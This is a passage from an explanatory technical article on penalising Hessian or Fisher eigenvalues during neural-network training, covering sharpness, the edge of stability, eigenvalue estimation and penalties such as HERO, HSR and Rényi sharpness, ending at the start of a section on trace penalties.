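# Penalising the eigenvalues of the Hessian or Fisher matrix when training neural networks

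## Curvature matrices, their eigenvalues and flat minima

Eigenvalue penalties are regularisation methods for neural networks. Training a network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output for each input, until the error on a set of training examples is low. Many settings of the weights reach a low error, but the error rises faster around some than around others when the weights change slightly. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes this rise, and its few largest eigenvalues correspond to the directions in which the error rises fastest. An eigenvalue penalty adds a term to the training objective that grows with those eigenvalues, so that training favours solutions around which the error rises slowly. The usual motive is a hypothesis from the 1990s that such solutions make fewer errors on new data. Some penalties use the Fisher matrix, a related matrix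 from statistics, instead of the Hessian.

### The loss around a minimum

The vector θ contains all the network's weights. The training loss L(θ) is the average error over the training examples, measured by squared error when the network predicts a number and by cross-entropy when it sorts inputs into classes. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The gradient ∇L is the vector of first derivatives of the loss and points in the direction of fastest increase. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating the update θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate, or step size. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient on all the training data, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch at each step.

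The Hessian H holds the second derivatives: its entry in row i and column j is the derivative of the loss with respect to weights i and j. At a minimum θ* the gradient is zero, so for a small displacement d the second-order expansion of the loss is

L(θ* + d) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ dᵀHd.

An eigenvector of H is a direction v that H only scales, Hv = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. Because H is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors v1, v2, …, with eigenvalues λ1 ≥ λ2 ≥ …, and the quadratic term splits into ½ Σ λi(vi·d)². A step of length t along vi therefore raises the loss by about ½λit². The largest eigenvalue, λ1, gives the largest increase for a given step length, and most papers call it the sharpness. The sum of all the eigenvalues is the trace. An eigenvalue of zero means that the loss is flat to second order along its eigenvector, and a negative one, possible only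 away from a minimum, means that the loss curves downwards.

### A model with two weights

The Hessian can be worked out by hand for a network with two weights, a and b, that computes f(x) = abx. With one training point, x = 1 with target y = 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every pair with ab = 1 fits the point exactly, so the minima form a curve. The Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 2ab − 1 off the diagonal. On the curve of minima, 2ab − 1 equals 1, so the trace is a² + b² and the determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0. The eigenvalues are therefore a² + b² and 0. The eigenvector for 0 is (a, −b), which is tangent to the curve, and the eigenvector for a² + b² is (b, a), which is perpendicular to it.

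At (1, 1) this gives λ1 = 2, and at (4, ¼) it gives 16.06. The network computes the same function, f(x) = x, at both points, but a step of length 0.1 along v1 raises the loss by about 0.01 from the first point and about 0.08 from the second.

The formula a² + b² is a special case of a more general one. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2025) derives the exact λ1 at every minimum of a model that multiplies matrices together to match a target matrix. With two factors and a loss without the ½, λ1 is twice the sum of the factors' squared spectral norms (a matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch a vector). Including the ½ halves λ1, which gives a² + b² when the factors are single numbers. The flattest minima are those whose two factors have equal spectral norms, here a = b = 1 or a = b = −1.

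In the two-weight model the trace equals λ1, so minimising one minimises the other. With larger matrices the two can differ. Kamber and Parhi factorise a diagonal target with entries 11, 2 and 1 unevenly, splitting the 2 into ⅔ and 3. This gives a λ1 of 44, the lowest value any exact factorisation can have. An even split also gives 44, but the trace of its Hessian is about 168, compared with about 201 for the uneven split. A minimum can therefore be as flat as possible when measured by λ1 but not when measured by the trace, and Kamber and Parhi note that the literature has not settled on either measure.

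### The Fisher matrix and its empirical version

The Fisher matrix F is defined by treating the network as a probability model, which gives a distribution over possible labels for each input x. The loss on an example is then minus the log-probability of its label. Cross-entropy fits this description directly, and squared error fits it if the distribution is a Gaussian centred on the network's output. F is the average of ggᵀ over the training inputs and over labels drawn from the network's own distribution for each input, where g is the gradient of the loss for that input and drawn label. Dangel, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare this definition with that of the empirical Fisher, which differs only in computing g from the true training label instead of a drawn one.

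Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, point out that many statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for what machine-learning researchers call the Fisher. They also stress that the machine-learning empirical Fisher is not a sampled estimate of F, because training labels are not samples from the network's predictions.

F approximates the Hessian H when the network fits its data well. H is the sum of a Gauss-Newton part, which treats the network as linear in its weights, and a remainder weighted by the prediction errors. For squared error and standard cross-entropy, F equals the Gauss-Newton part, so F and H differ only by the remainder, which shrinks with the errors and is zero at a perfect fit.

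The two-weight model illustrates all of this. With a Gaussian of variance 1, the gradient for a drawn label ŷ is (ab − ŷ) times the vector (b, a), and the average of (ab − ŷ)² over the model's own draws is 1. So F has b² and a² on its diagonal and ab elsewhere, whatever the values of a and b. It differs from H only by ab − 1 in the two off-diagonal entries, which is zero on the curve of minima. The empirical Fisher is (ab − 1)² times F. It is zero at every minimum, including the sharp one at (4, ¼) and the flat one at (1, 1), so it can't be used to distinguish them.

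Kunstner and colleagues make the same objection for large networks. These networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so the gradients of individual examples go to nearly zero, while the Hessian generally does not. The empirical Fisher approaches F at a minimum only if the model can represent the true data distribution and has seen enough data for its capacity. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, had already called the empirical Fisher considerably less useful than F as a curvature matrix. Using the empirical Fisher doesn't save computation either, since an unbiased estimate of F, made by drawing one label per input from the model, takes the same amount.

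*Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (Jastrzębski, Arpit et al., 2021) found that the traces of F and H stay close to each other throughout training on image-classification tasks. This supports using F in place of H, at least for the trace, but does not show that the individual eigenvalues match. For regression, *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025) derives the stronger result that the two matrices have the same spectrum, but only at the optimal point.

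### Finding eigenvalues without the matrix

A network with seven billion weights has a Hessian H with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. The methods that find its eigenvalues need only the product Hv for a chosen vector v. For a fixed v, the gradient's dot product with v is a single number that depends on the weights, and the gradient of that number is Hv. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, a software library for these computations, say this takes one more backward pass through the network. Dangel and colleagues cite less favourable figures, with Hv taking two to four times as long to compute as a gradient and using two to three times the memory.

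A second way to approximate the product of the Hessian and a vector v uses only ordinary gradients: the gradient ∇L at θ − εv is subtracted from the gradient at θ + εv, and the difference is divided by 2ε. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, used this method to estimate spectra for language models of up to 100 billion weights, because it works when the weights are spread over many processors. Rounding limits the accuracy, and they give typical errors of about 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and about 10⁻² in the 16-bit format common in large-scale training.

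Power iteration estimates λ1 from these products. It starts from a random vector v, then repeatedly multiplies v by H and rescales it to length one. Each multiplication stretches the component along vi by λi, so the component whose eigenvalue is largest in size comes to dominate, and vᵀHv converges to that eigenvalue. The error in the direction shrinks by a factor of roughly |λ2/λ1| per round, so the method is slow when the top two eigenvalues are close together. In the two-weight model, λ2 is zero at a minimum, so a single multiplication gives the direction of v1. To track λ1 during training, *Taming Curvature* (2026) starts each estimate from the previous training step's eigenvector, because the eigenvector usually changes very little between steps.

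The Lanczos method extracts more information from the same products. It keeps the directions that earlier products revealed and compresses H to a small matrix with non-zero entries only on and next to the diagonal. After m products, the m eigenvalues of the small matrix approximate the extreme eigenvalues of H. They also have weights that sum to one, and averaging the results over several random starting vectors gives an estimate of the whole spectrum. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) ran Lanczos for 1,200 products on both the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix. In finite precision, the directions gradually stop being perpendicular. Unless the program corrects for this, the output includes extra copies of eigenvalues already found, known as ghosts.

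Estimating curvature is not routine in large training runs. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) notes that fast attention code often doesn't support second derivatives, and that the estimate can take hundreds of iterations and still fail to converge. Most studies of sharpness have therefore used networks of around ten million weights. The problem is harder for a penalty, which needs the estimate repeatedly during training.

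### A bulk and a few outliers

In trained classifiers, almost all the eigenvalues lie near zero (the bulk) and a handful are much larger (the outliers). *A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks* (Sankar, Khasbage and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier findings that there are about as many outliers as classes, and reports the same pattern in the Hessians of individual layers for several standard image networks. The spectrum of H also nearly matched that of its Gauss-Newton part.

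*Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports the nine largest eigenvalues for one classifier, estimated from 512 training examples, as 522, 296, 262, 176, 139, 96, 75, 58 and 43. The last few were already close to the bulk. The estimate of λ1 was 897 from 64 examples and 463 from 256. The order of the eigenvalues and the gap above the bulk persisted across these sample sizes, but a penalty that uses λ1 estimated from a small batch will depend on a very noisy value.

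Granziol and colleagues, in *HessFormer* (2025), found large negative eigenvalues in the Hessian spectra of language models. For the Pythia models, whose training data are public, these disappeared when the estimate used a larger share of that data, but they remained on text the models had not trained on. The pattern of a few sharp directions and a bulk near zero therefore describes a network on its own training loss, and may not hold for the same network on another loss.

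### The limit that the learning rate sets

Gradient descent restricts λ1 even without a penalty in the objective. On the one-dimensional quadratic ½λx², a step with learning rate η is x ← x − ηλx, which multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. If λ is between 0 and 2/η, this factor lies between −1 and 1, and x moves closer to the minimum at 0. If λ is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, and x jumps across the minimum and lands further away each time. With many weights, the same rule applies separately along each eigenvector, so gradient descent diverges when λ1 exceeds 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the limit with eigenvalues of 20 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.09, the limit is 22.2 and training converges. At 0.11, the limit is 18.2, and training diverges along the direction with eigenvalue 20 while converging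 along the other.

In the two-weight model with a learning rate of 0.2, the limit is 10, so the minimum at (1, 1) is stable and the one at (4, ¼) is not. Unless it lands exactly on a minimum, gradient descent can settle only where a² + b² is at most 10. Kamber and Parhi tested the prediction on a product of three matrices, starting the weights within 10⁻¹² of a known minimum, displaced along v1. The weights converged when η was at most 2/λ1. When η was larger, they moved away from that minimum, the training error spiked, and they settled at a different minimum unless η was very large.

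In real networks, λ1 changes during training. Cohen and colleagues trained a range of networks with full-batch gradient descent and found that λ1 tends to rise while it is below 2/η, an effect they named progressive sharpening. The rise can be large. In one image network, trained with steps small enough to approximate continuous time, λ1 went from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. With ordinary steps, λ1 climbs to 2/η and then hovers at or just above that value while the loss falls unevenly, a regime called the edge of stability. In one run with η = 0.01, λ1 reached the limit of 200, the weights began to oscillate along v1, the loss spiked about 215 steps later, and training then continued. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in another run, λ1 immediately began rising again and stopped at the new limit of 300.

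Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why training does not diverge. Suppose the weights swing a distance s to either side along v1. Averaged over the two sides, the gradient is approximately ∇L + ½s²∇λ1, where the second term comes from the third derivatives of the loss. This term has the form of an eigenvalue penalty that gets stronger as the swing grows, so descent along the average gradient lowers both the loss and λ1. Once λ1 drops below 2/η, the swing shrinks. This cannot happen on a pure quadratic, because its curvature is the same everywhere. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) uses the same averaging approach.

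Later work has narrowed the claim. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained the same small networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers and learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to above 1. The final λ1 followed the reciprocal rule only at high learning rates. At intermediate rates it rose with the learning rate, in a way that depended on the network but hardly at all on the optimiser. At the lowest rates it fell below its starting value, and progressive sharpening did not occur. So 2/η is an upper limit, which a run may never reach if its learning rate is small or its training is too short.

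The limit on λ1 depends on the optimiser. For standard momentum β, Cohen and colleagues derived a limit of (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η for the common setting β = 0.9. Under SGD with small batches, λ1 does not settle at a fixed value, though large steps and small batches both keep it lower. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) extends the idea to that setting. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales the step for each weight. Its limit applies to the largest eigenvalue of a correspondingly rescaled Hessian, so λ1 of the plain Hessian has no fixed limit. Muon, a newer optimiser, reshapes the update of each weight matrix as a whole. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments on models of 22 million to one billion weights, in which the balance point was at an effective curvature different from the usual sharpness.

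For large models the evidence is partly indirect. Kalra and colleagues trained GPT-style networks using Adam with weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero). The rescaled sharpness fell while the learning rate warmed up, stayed at the threshold while the rate was constant, and rose as the rate decayed. For OLMo-2, an open language model with seven billion weights, they instead measured critical sharpness, which takes only five or six forward passes. It is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic, critical sharpness is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so it can be well below λ1. It fell early in OLMo-2's training and then rose for the rest of training. This is good evidence that sharpening happens at that scale, but it does not show that λ1 is at the threshold.

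Tests of an eigenvalue penalty have to account for this ceiling, because a lower λ1 at the end of a run may be due as much to a larger learning rate as to the penalty. A fair comparison tunes both. The penalty may itself affect the ceiling, since Kamber and Parhi cite a 2025 observation by Liang and colleagues that explicit regularisation seems to break the edge-of-stability pattern.

### The flat-minimum hypothesis

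Lowering the training loss is a means to low error on new data. The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's error on new data and its error on the training data. *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) proposed that networks at flat minima generalise better than networks at sharp ones. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar et al., 2016) revived the idea and linked small-batch training to flatter minima and better results on new data.

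The usual explanation for the hypothesis assumes that the loss on new data is the training loss shifted slightly, because the two sets of examples differ by chance. If the shift moves the minimum by a distance t along v1, the loss on new data at the trained weights is ½λ1t² above its minimum. For the same shift, this excess is eight times as large when λ1 = 16 as when λ1 = 2. On this account, a penalty that lowers λ1 without raising the training loss should narrow the generalisation gap.

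## Penalising the largest eigenvalue and other functions of the spectrum

The most direct eigenvalue penalty adds a multiple of λ1 to the training loss, so that training minimises

J(θ) = L(θ) + μλ1(θ),

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. At a minimum of L, a displacement of length ρ raises the loss by at most about ½ρ²λ1. With μ = ½ρ², J therefore approximates the highest loss within a distance ρ of the minimum. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022) uses this expansion to relate the penalty to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that updates the weights with a gradient from a nearby point of higher loss: penalising λ1 penalises an upper bound on SAM's objective.

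### The gradient of an eigenvalue

Gradient descent on J needs the gradient of λ1. Since v1 has length one, λ1 = v1ᵀHv1. When a weight θk changes, both H and v1 change, and the product rule gives

∂λ1/∂θk = v1ᵀ(∂H/∂θk)v1 + 2(∂v1/∂θk)ᵀHv1.

Because Hv1 = λ1v1, the second term equals 2λ1(∂v1/∂θk)ᵀv1. This is zero, since v1 keeps its length and can only change in directions perpendicular to itself. That leaves

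∂λ1/∂θk = v1ᵀ(∂H/∂θk)v1.

The entries of ∂H/∂θk are third derivatives of the loss, so the gradient of λ1 is the third derivative applied twice to v1, written ∇³L(v1, v1). Luo, Truong and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They take it from Magnus (1985) and assume that λ1 > λ2.

The derivation also shows that a program can treat v1 as a constant. It finds v1 by power iteration, computes the single number v1ᵀHv1 from a Hessian-vector product, and differentiates that number once more. Three ordinary gradients give an approximation:

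∇³L(v1, v1) ≈ [∇L(θ + εv1) + ∇L(θ − εv1) − 2∇L(θ)] / ε².

At the edge of stability, the weights oscillate along v1, which produces the same term even without a penalty. Dividing by ε² magnifies rounding errors, so the approximation needs more numerical precision than the similar one for Hv.

Finding v1 takes most of the computation. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) used ten inner iterations per step for a similar penalty, on the Hessian with respect to the network's inputs instead of its weights. If each Hessian-vector product takes as long as two to four gradients, ten of them add the time of 20 to 40 gradients to every training step. Starting from the previous step's eigenvector reduces the number of iterations needed. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) also had to do without fast attention code to measure λ1 at one checkpoint per model,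 and a penalty would have to do without it throughout training.

Away from a minimum, power iteration can also converge to a negative eigenvalue, if that eigenvalue has the largest absolute value. Minimising vᵀHv would then make it more negative. *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization* (2022), which also concerns derivatives with respect to inputs, avoids this by minimising the spectral norm. The spectral norm of a symmetric matrix is its largest absolute eigenvalue.

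### Following the penalty along a valley

The two-weight model f(x) = abx has a valley of minima at ab = 1, where λ1 = a² + b². Applying the third-derivative formula on the valley gives

∇λ1 = (2a(a² + 2b²), 2b(2a² + b²)) / (a² + b²),

which is about (8.03, 1.00) at (4, ¼). With a learning rate of 0.1, the stability limit is 20, so plain gradient descent that starts at (4, ¼) stays there.

With a penalty of strength μ = 0.01, the first step lowers both weights, to about (3.992, 0.249), and takes them slightly off the valley, to ab = 0.994. The loss gradient is then no longer zero, and on the next step it raises b, which brings ab back towards 1. Together, the penalty and the loss gradient move the weights slowly along the valley, with a falling and b rising.

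The difference a² − b² measures progress. The loss gradient leaves it almost unchanged, while the penalty multiplies it by about 1 − 4ημ = 0.996 at each step. It falls from 15.94 to 3.75 in about 360 steps, when the weights are near (2, ½) and λ1 is about 4.25. After about 1,250 steps, a and b differ by 0.05.

Training ends slightly short of (1, 1), because the penalty's gradient isn't zero at that point. When a = b, λ1 equals 3a² − 1 as long as a² is at least ½, and J has its minimum at a² = 1 − 3μ. With μ = 0.01, the network outputs 0.97 instead of the target 1, and λ1 is 1.91 instead of 2. A smaller μ reduces this error but makes the slide along the valley proportionally slower. Alternatively, one can switch off the penalty near the end of training, when the weights have reached the flatter part of the valley.

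### When the top two eigenvalues tie

The formula for the gradient fails when λ1 = λ2, because v1 is then not unique. In the two-weight model this happens at a = b = 1/√2, where H is ½ times the identity, so every direction is an eigenvector with eigenvalue ½. The formula gives a gradient of (2.12, 2.12) for v = (1, 1)/√2 but (−0.71, −0.71), which points the opposite way, for v = (1, −1)/√2. Power iteration returns a direction that depends on its random start, so the computed gradient is arbitrary.

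The underlying problem is a kink in λ1. Along the line a = b, λ1 equals 3a² − 1 above the tie and 1 − a² below it, so it increases in both directions away from the tie.

Penalising λ1 makes ties more likely because it lowers the largest eigenvalue towards the second largest. If μ is ⅙ or more in the two-weight model, the minimum of J lies at the tie, and gradient descent with a fixed step size jumps back and forth across it. Power iteration slows down even when the two eigenvalues are only close to each other.

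### Other functions of the spectrum

A more general penalty applies a function g to every eigenvalue and adds up the results, R = Σg(λi). Each eigenvalue has its own gradient, ∇λi = ∇³L(vi, vi), and the chain rule gives

∇R = Σ g′(λi)∇λi.

The derivative g′(λi) is thus the weight that the penalty gives to eigenvalue i. If g is smooth, equal eigenvalues cause no difficulty, because they get equal weights and the sum of their gradients is the same whichever eigenvectors are chosen. A penalty on λ1 alone gives weight 1 to the largest eigenvalue and 0 to the rest.

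The table gives the weights for a Hessian with eigenvalues 100 and 1, and shows how much each penalty falls when one eigenvalue halves.

| Penalty | g(λ) | Weight g′(λ) | Weight on 100 | Weight on 1 | Fall if 100 halves | Fall if 1 halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ1 | none | 1 for the largest, 0 for others | 1 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Trace | λ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Sum of squares | λ² | 2λ | 200 | 2 | 7,500 | 0.75 |
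| Log-determinant | log λ | 1/λ | 0.01 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Only the ratio of the weights matters, because scaling them all by the same factor is equivalent to scaling μ. The sum of squares gives the larger eigenvalue 100 times the weight of the smaller one, while the log-determinant gives the smaller one 100 times the weight of the larger. Halving any eigenvalue lowers the log-determinant by the same amount. The log-determinant arises in Bayesian training, and in practice it needs a positive constant added to each eigenvalue, because log λ goes to minus infinity as λ approaches zero.

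In a real network the bulk also matters to the trace, because it contains so many eigenvalues. Suppose a network has ten million weights, with one eigenvalue of 100 and all the others at 0.0001. The bulk contributes 1,000 to the trace, ten times as much as the outlier, but only 0.1 to the sum of squared eigenvalues, which is about 10,000. A trace penalty can therefore fall a lot without any change in λ1.

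*A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms* (Tahmasebi et al., 2024) extends SAM to other functions of the Hessian. Frob-SAM targets the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and Det-SAM targets the determinant.

### λ1-flat and trace-flat solutions

Weighting the eigenvalues differently can lead to different solutions, even when every solution fits the data exactly. In Kamber and Parhi's factorisation of the diagonal matrix with entries 11, 2 and 1, λ1 is 44 whether the 2 is split evenly or unevenly (as ⅔ and 3). If the two factors are diagonal, with entries li and ri, the non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian are 2(li² + rj²) for all pairs i and j. The second-largest eigenvalue is therefore 26 for the even split and 40 for the uneven one.

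A λ1 penalty does not correct this. Splitting the 2 into s and 2/s, and the other entries evenly, leaves λ1 at 44 for every s between about 0.60 and 3.32. The trace has a single minimum in this range, at s = √2, so a trace penalty would make the split even.

Penalising the largest eigenvalue can also conflict with penalising the trace. Suppose a model multiplies a number l by a vector r to match a target vector with four entries and length 1. With the same squared-error loss, the Hessian at a minimum has one eigenvalue of 2(l² + |r|²), three of 2l² and one of zero. Among the minima, the largest eigenvalue is lowest when l and |r| are both 1, which gives nonzero eigenvalues of 4, 2, 2 and 2. The trace is lowest when l² = ½ and |r|² = 2, which gives 5, 1, 1 and 1. Moving from the first solution to the second lowers the trace from 10 to 8 but raises the largest eigenvalue from 4 to 5.

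Both solutions produce the same output, so they are equally accurate. Kamber and Parhi make the same point about their whole setting, where all the minima generalise equally well if the training inputs span every input direction. The examples show that the choice of penalty affects which weights training finds, but they can't show which penalty gives better accuracy.

### HERO: an estimate of the sum of squares

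Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *HERO*, penalise the sum of squared eigenvalues without computing any eigenvectors. They wanted networks that generalise better and also tolerate quantisation, the rounding of weights to a few bits so that a model fits on a device such as a phone. Rounding displaces the weights, and a displacement from a minimum of the loss must be at least about √(2c/λ1) long to raise the loss by c. In the two-weight model, for c = 0.01, this length is 0.1 at (1, 1) and 0.035 at (4, ¼).

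HERO starts from an identity: if the entries of z are independent standard normal numbers, the average of |Hz|² is exactly Σλi². The difference between the gradients at θ + hz and θ, divided by h, approximates Hz. Averaging over many random vectors would be slow, so HERO uses one direction, that of the gradient. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient g on a batch.
2. Move each layer's weights along its part of g, by a distance that depends on the size of the layer's weights.
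3. Compute the gradient at the new point, and the squared length G of its difference from g.
4. Backpropagate through G, and add a multiple of the result to the gradient from part 3, together with weight decay.

This takes two ordinary gradients and one backward pass through a gradient, compared with one gradient for plain SGD. It takes much less computation than ten rounds of power iteration.

The saving comes from approximation. If z has components ci along the eigenvectors of H, whose eigenvalues are λi, then |Hz|² equals Σci²λi². Using the gradient direction for z therefore weights each squared eigenvalue by the gradient's squared component along its eigenvector, and eigenvalues whose eigenvectors are perpendicular to the gradient contribute nothing. Yang and colleagues justify the choice with earlier findings that the gradient often points in directions of high curvature.

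In part 4, HERO makes a more drastic approximation by differentiating G with respect to the shifted weights while holding g fixed. For small h this gives approximately 2hH²z, which contains no third derivative. On a purely quadratic loss, the eigenvalues are constant, so an exact penalty would have zero gradient, but HERO's term would still move the weights. Third derivatives enter only in terms proportional to h². These terms may still matter, since the experiments used h = 0.5 or 1, but the update is not simply the gradient of an eigenvalue penalty.

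Yang and colleagues compared HERO with SGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. For three image networks, HERO's test accuracy was higher than SGD's by 0.62, 2.58 and 0.90 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and by 1.20, 3.78 and 1.48 points on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, one network reached 71.05% with HERO and 70.74% with SGD. The gains were larger when training labels were corrupted. When random labels replaced 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels, one network reached 72.11% with HERO and 42.17% with SGD.

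Part of the improvement comes from taking the gradient at the shifted point, which HERO borrows from SAM. An ablation on one CIFAR-10 network separates the two effects:

| Training method | Accuracy at full precision | Accuracy with 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 92.45% | 85.88% |
| Shifted gradient only | 94.06% | 91.61% |
| HERO | 95.03% | 93.45% |

The shifted gradient accounts for 1.61 of the 2.58 points gained at full precision, and the Hessian term for the other 0.97. Yang and colleagues tuned the penalty strength over six values but gave every method the same initial learning rate, so better-tuned SGD might close some of the gap with HERO. They tracked curvature by |Hz| along the perturbation rather than by λ1. Towards the end of training, HERO had the lowest |Hz| and the smallest generalisation gap.

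### Hessian Spectral Range regularisation: a bound in closed form

Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima*, replace λ1 with an upper bound that needs no eigenvectors. The Wolkowicz-Styan bound uses only the mean m and the standard deviation s of the D eigenvalues:

λ1 ≤ m + √(D − 1) s.

If λ1 exceeds the mean by d, the other D − 1 deviations from the mean add up to −d. The sum of their squares is at least d²/(D − 1), with equality when these deviations are all equal. The sum of all D squared deviations, Ds², is therefore at least d² + d²/(D − 1), which rearranges to d ≤ √(D − 1) s.

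The mean m is the trace of H divided by D, and s² is the trace of H² divided by D, minus m². For the eigenvalues 100 and 1, m is 50.5 and s is 49.5, so the bound is 100. The bound is exact when the eigenvalues below the largest are equal, and looser when there are several outliers. For the nine outliers listed in the previous section, from 522 down to 43, and a large bulk at zero, it would be about 706. In a large network with such a spectrum, m is negligible and the bound is close to the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is the Frobenius norm of H, so penalising the bound would be much like penalising that norm.

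Hessian Spectral Range (HSR) regularisation adds the bound's gradient to the loss gradient. The smallest eigenvalue is at least m − √(D − 1) s, so reducing s also raises this lower limit, and the penalty tends to lift negative eigenvalues towards zero. The name refers to this second effect.

The gradient of the bound has an exact formula only for a network with one hidden layer, trained with cross-entropy to sort inputs into two classes. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) had derived the bound for this network and predicted that it grows when the training inputs point in similar directions. In the newer formula, pairs of similar inputs also contribute strongly to the gradient, though less with a sigmoid activation than with a linear one. Examples that the network classifies correctly with high confidence contribute almost nothing.

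The computation requires no power iteration. Its running time grows linearly with the number of weights but roughly with the square of the number of training examples, because the trace of H² involves a sum over all pairs of examples. Fifty examples make 2,500 ordered pairs, and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would make 2.5 billion.

The experiments used a network with 13 weights, 50 training points from two overlapping Gaussian distributions, and 1,000 test points. Omae and colleagues first ran plain gradient descent from 3,000 random starts and found 1,124 distinct end points. They kept the starts that led to the 113 sharpest and 113 flattest end points, as measured by the bound. They retrained from these starts separately with HSR, with a penalty on the trace, and with adaptive SAM, which scales SAM's perturbation to the size of the weights. Each method ran for up to 5,000 iterations,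 followed by up to 5,000 iterations of plain gradient descent.

From the 113 sharp starting points, all three methods reached lower λ1 and higher test scores than plain gradient descent, and HSR and adaptive SAM did better than the trace penalty on both measures. From the 113 flat starting points, the methods reached similar λ1, but some adaptive SAM runs stopped at saddle points, where the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. Omae and colleagues saw no clear saddle in the HSR run they examined for comparison.

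The comparison with plain gradient descent overstates the benefit. The sharp starting points were chosen because plain training had ended badly from them, so almost any change to the training path could be expected to give a flatter result on average. It is also uncertain whether HSR ranks above the trace penalty. Both penalties had a coefficient of 0.01, but the trace and the bound are on different scales, so equal coefficients don't make the penalties equally strong.

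### Rényi sharpness: the spread of the spectrum

All the penalties so far fall when every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Rényi Sharpness*, propose a measure that ignores such changes and depends only on how unevenly the curvature is distributed. They divide each eigenvalue by the trace, giving fractions pi that sum to one, and compute the Rényi entropy

Hα = log(Σpiα) / (1 − α),

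where α is a positive constant other than 1 and, inside the sum, is the power to which each pi is raised. Rényi sharpness is −Hα, which is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal.

With α = ½, the Rényi sharpness is −0.18 for eigenvalues of 100 and 1, and −0.69 for two equal eigenvalues, whether both are 1 or both are 100. Raising the smaller eigenvalue from 1 to 100 therefore lowers the sharpness, which means that the weights on individual eigenvalues can be negative. For 100 and 1, the weights are about 0.0008 and −0.081, so a penalty would lower the large eigenvalue and raise the small one, with 100 times as strong a push on the small one. A network could reduce its Rényi sharpness while λ1, the trace and the sum of squares all increased.

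Zhang and colleagues argue that the spread predicts generalisation better than λ1 or the trace. They trained sets of networks with different settings and measured the Kendall rank correlation between sharpness and the generalisation gap. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings of the networks are identical, −1 if they are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For one image network on CIFAR-10, it was between 0.59 and 0.78 for Rényi sharpness computed on single layers, 0.48 for Rényi sharpness computed on the whole network, and −0.05 for the trace. These figures are somewhat biased towards Rényi sharpness, because Zhang and colleagues tried several values of α and plotted the one with the highest correlation.

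Training with the exact measure would take dozens of times as much computation as ordinary training. Rényi sharpness-aware minimisation (RSAM) instead replaces the Hessian with a diagonal matrix of the gradient's squared entries. It then updates the weights using a second gradient, computed at a point shifted along the first, so each step needs about two gradient computations. RSAM was unstable early in training, so each run began with plain SGD, for up to five epochs (passes through the training data) on easier tasks and about 20 on harder ones.

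With this substitution, the penalty uses the squared gradient entries to measure how evenly the gradient is distributed over the individual weights, which may not match how evenly the Hessian's eigenvalues are distributed. Good results with RSAM are therefore only weak evidence that an even spectrum helps.

Averaged over five runs per method, RSAM had the highest accuracy in all nine comparisons, two of which used pretrained networks. Its lead over plain SAM was at most 0.85 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, RSAM reached 63.33%, compared with 60.70% for SAM and 59.62% for SGD. Some of its leads over the next-best method were within the standard errors. For example, with the largest network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, RSAM reached 83.67% and adaptive SAM 83.56%. Eigen-SAM, a variant of SAM that explicitly targets λ1, did not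 beat plain SAM in any of the six comparisons that included it.

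## Penalising the trace of the Hessian

A trace penalty adds μ times the trace of H to the training loss. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so the penalty gives each one the same weight and acts on the bulk as well as on the outliers. Its practical advantage over a penalty on λ1 is that it needs no eigenvectors. The trace is also the sum of the diagonal entries of H, so it can be estimated from products of H with random vectors.

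### Hutchinson's estimator

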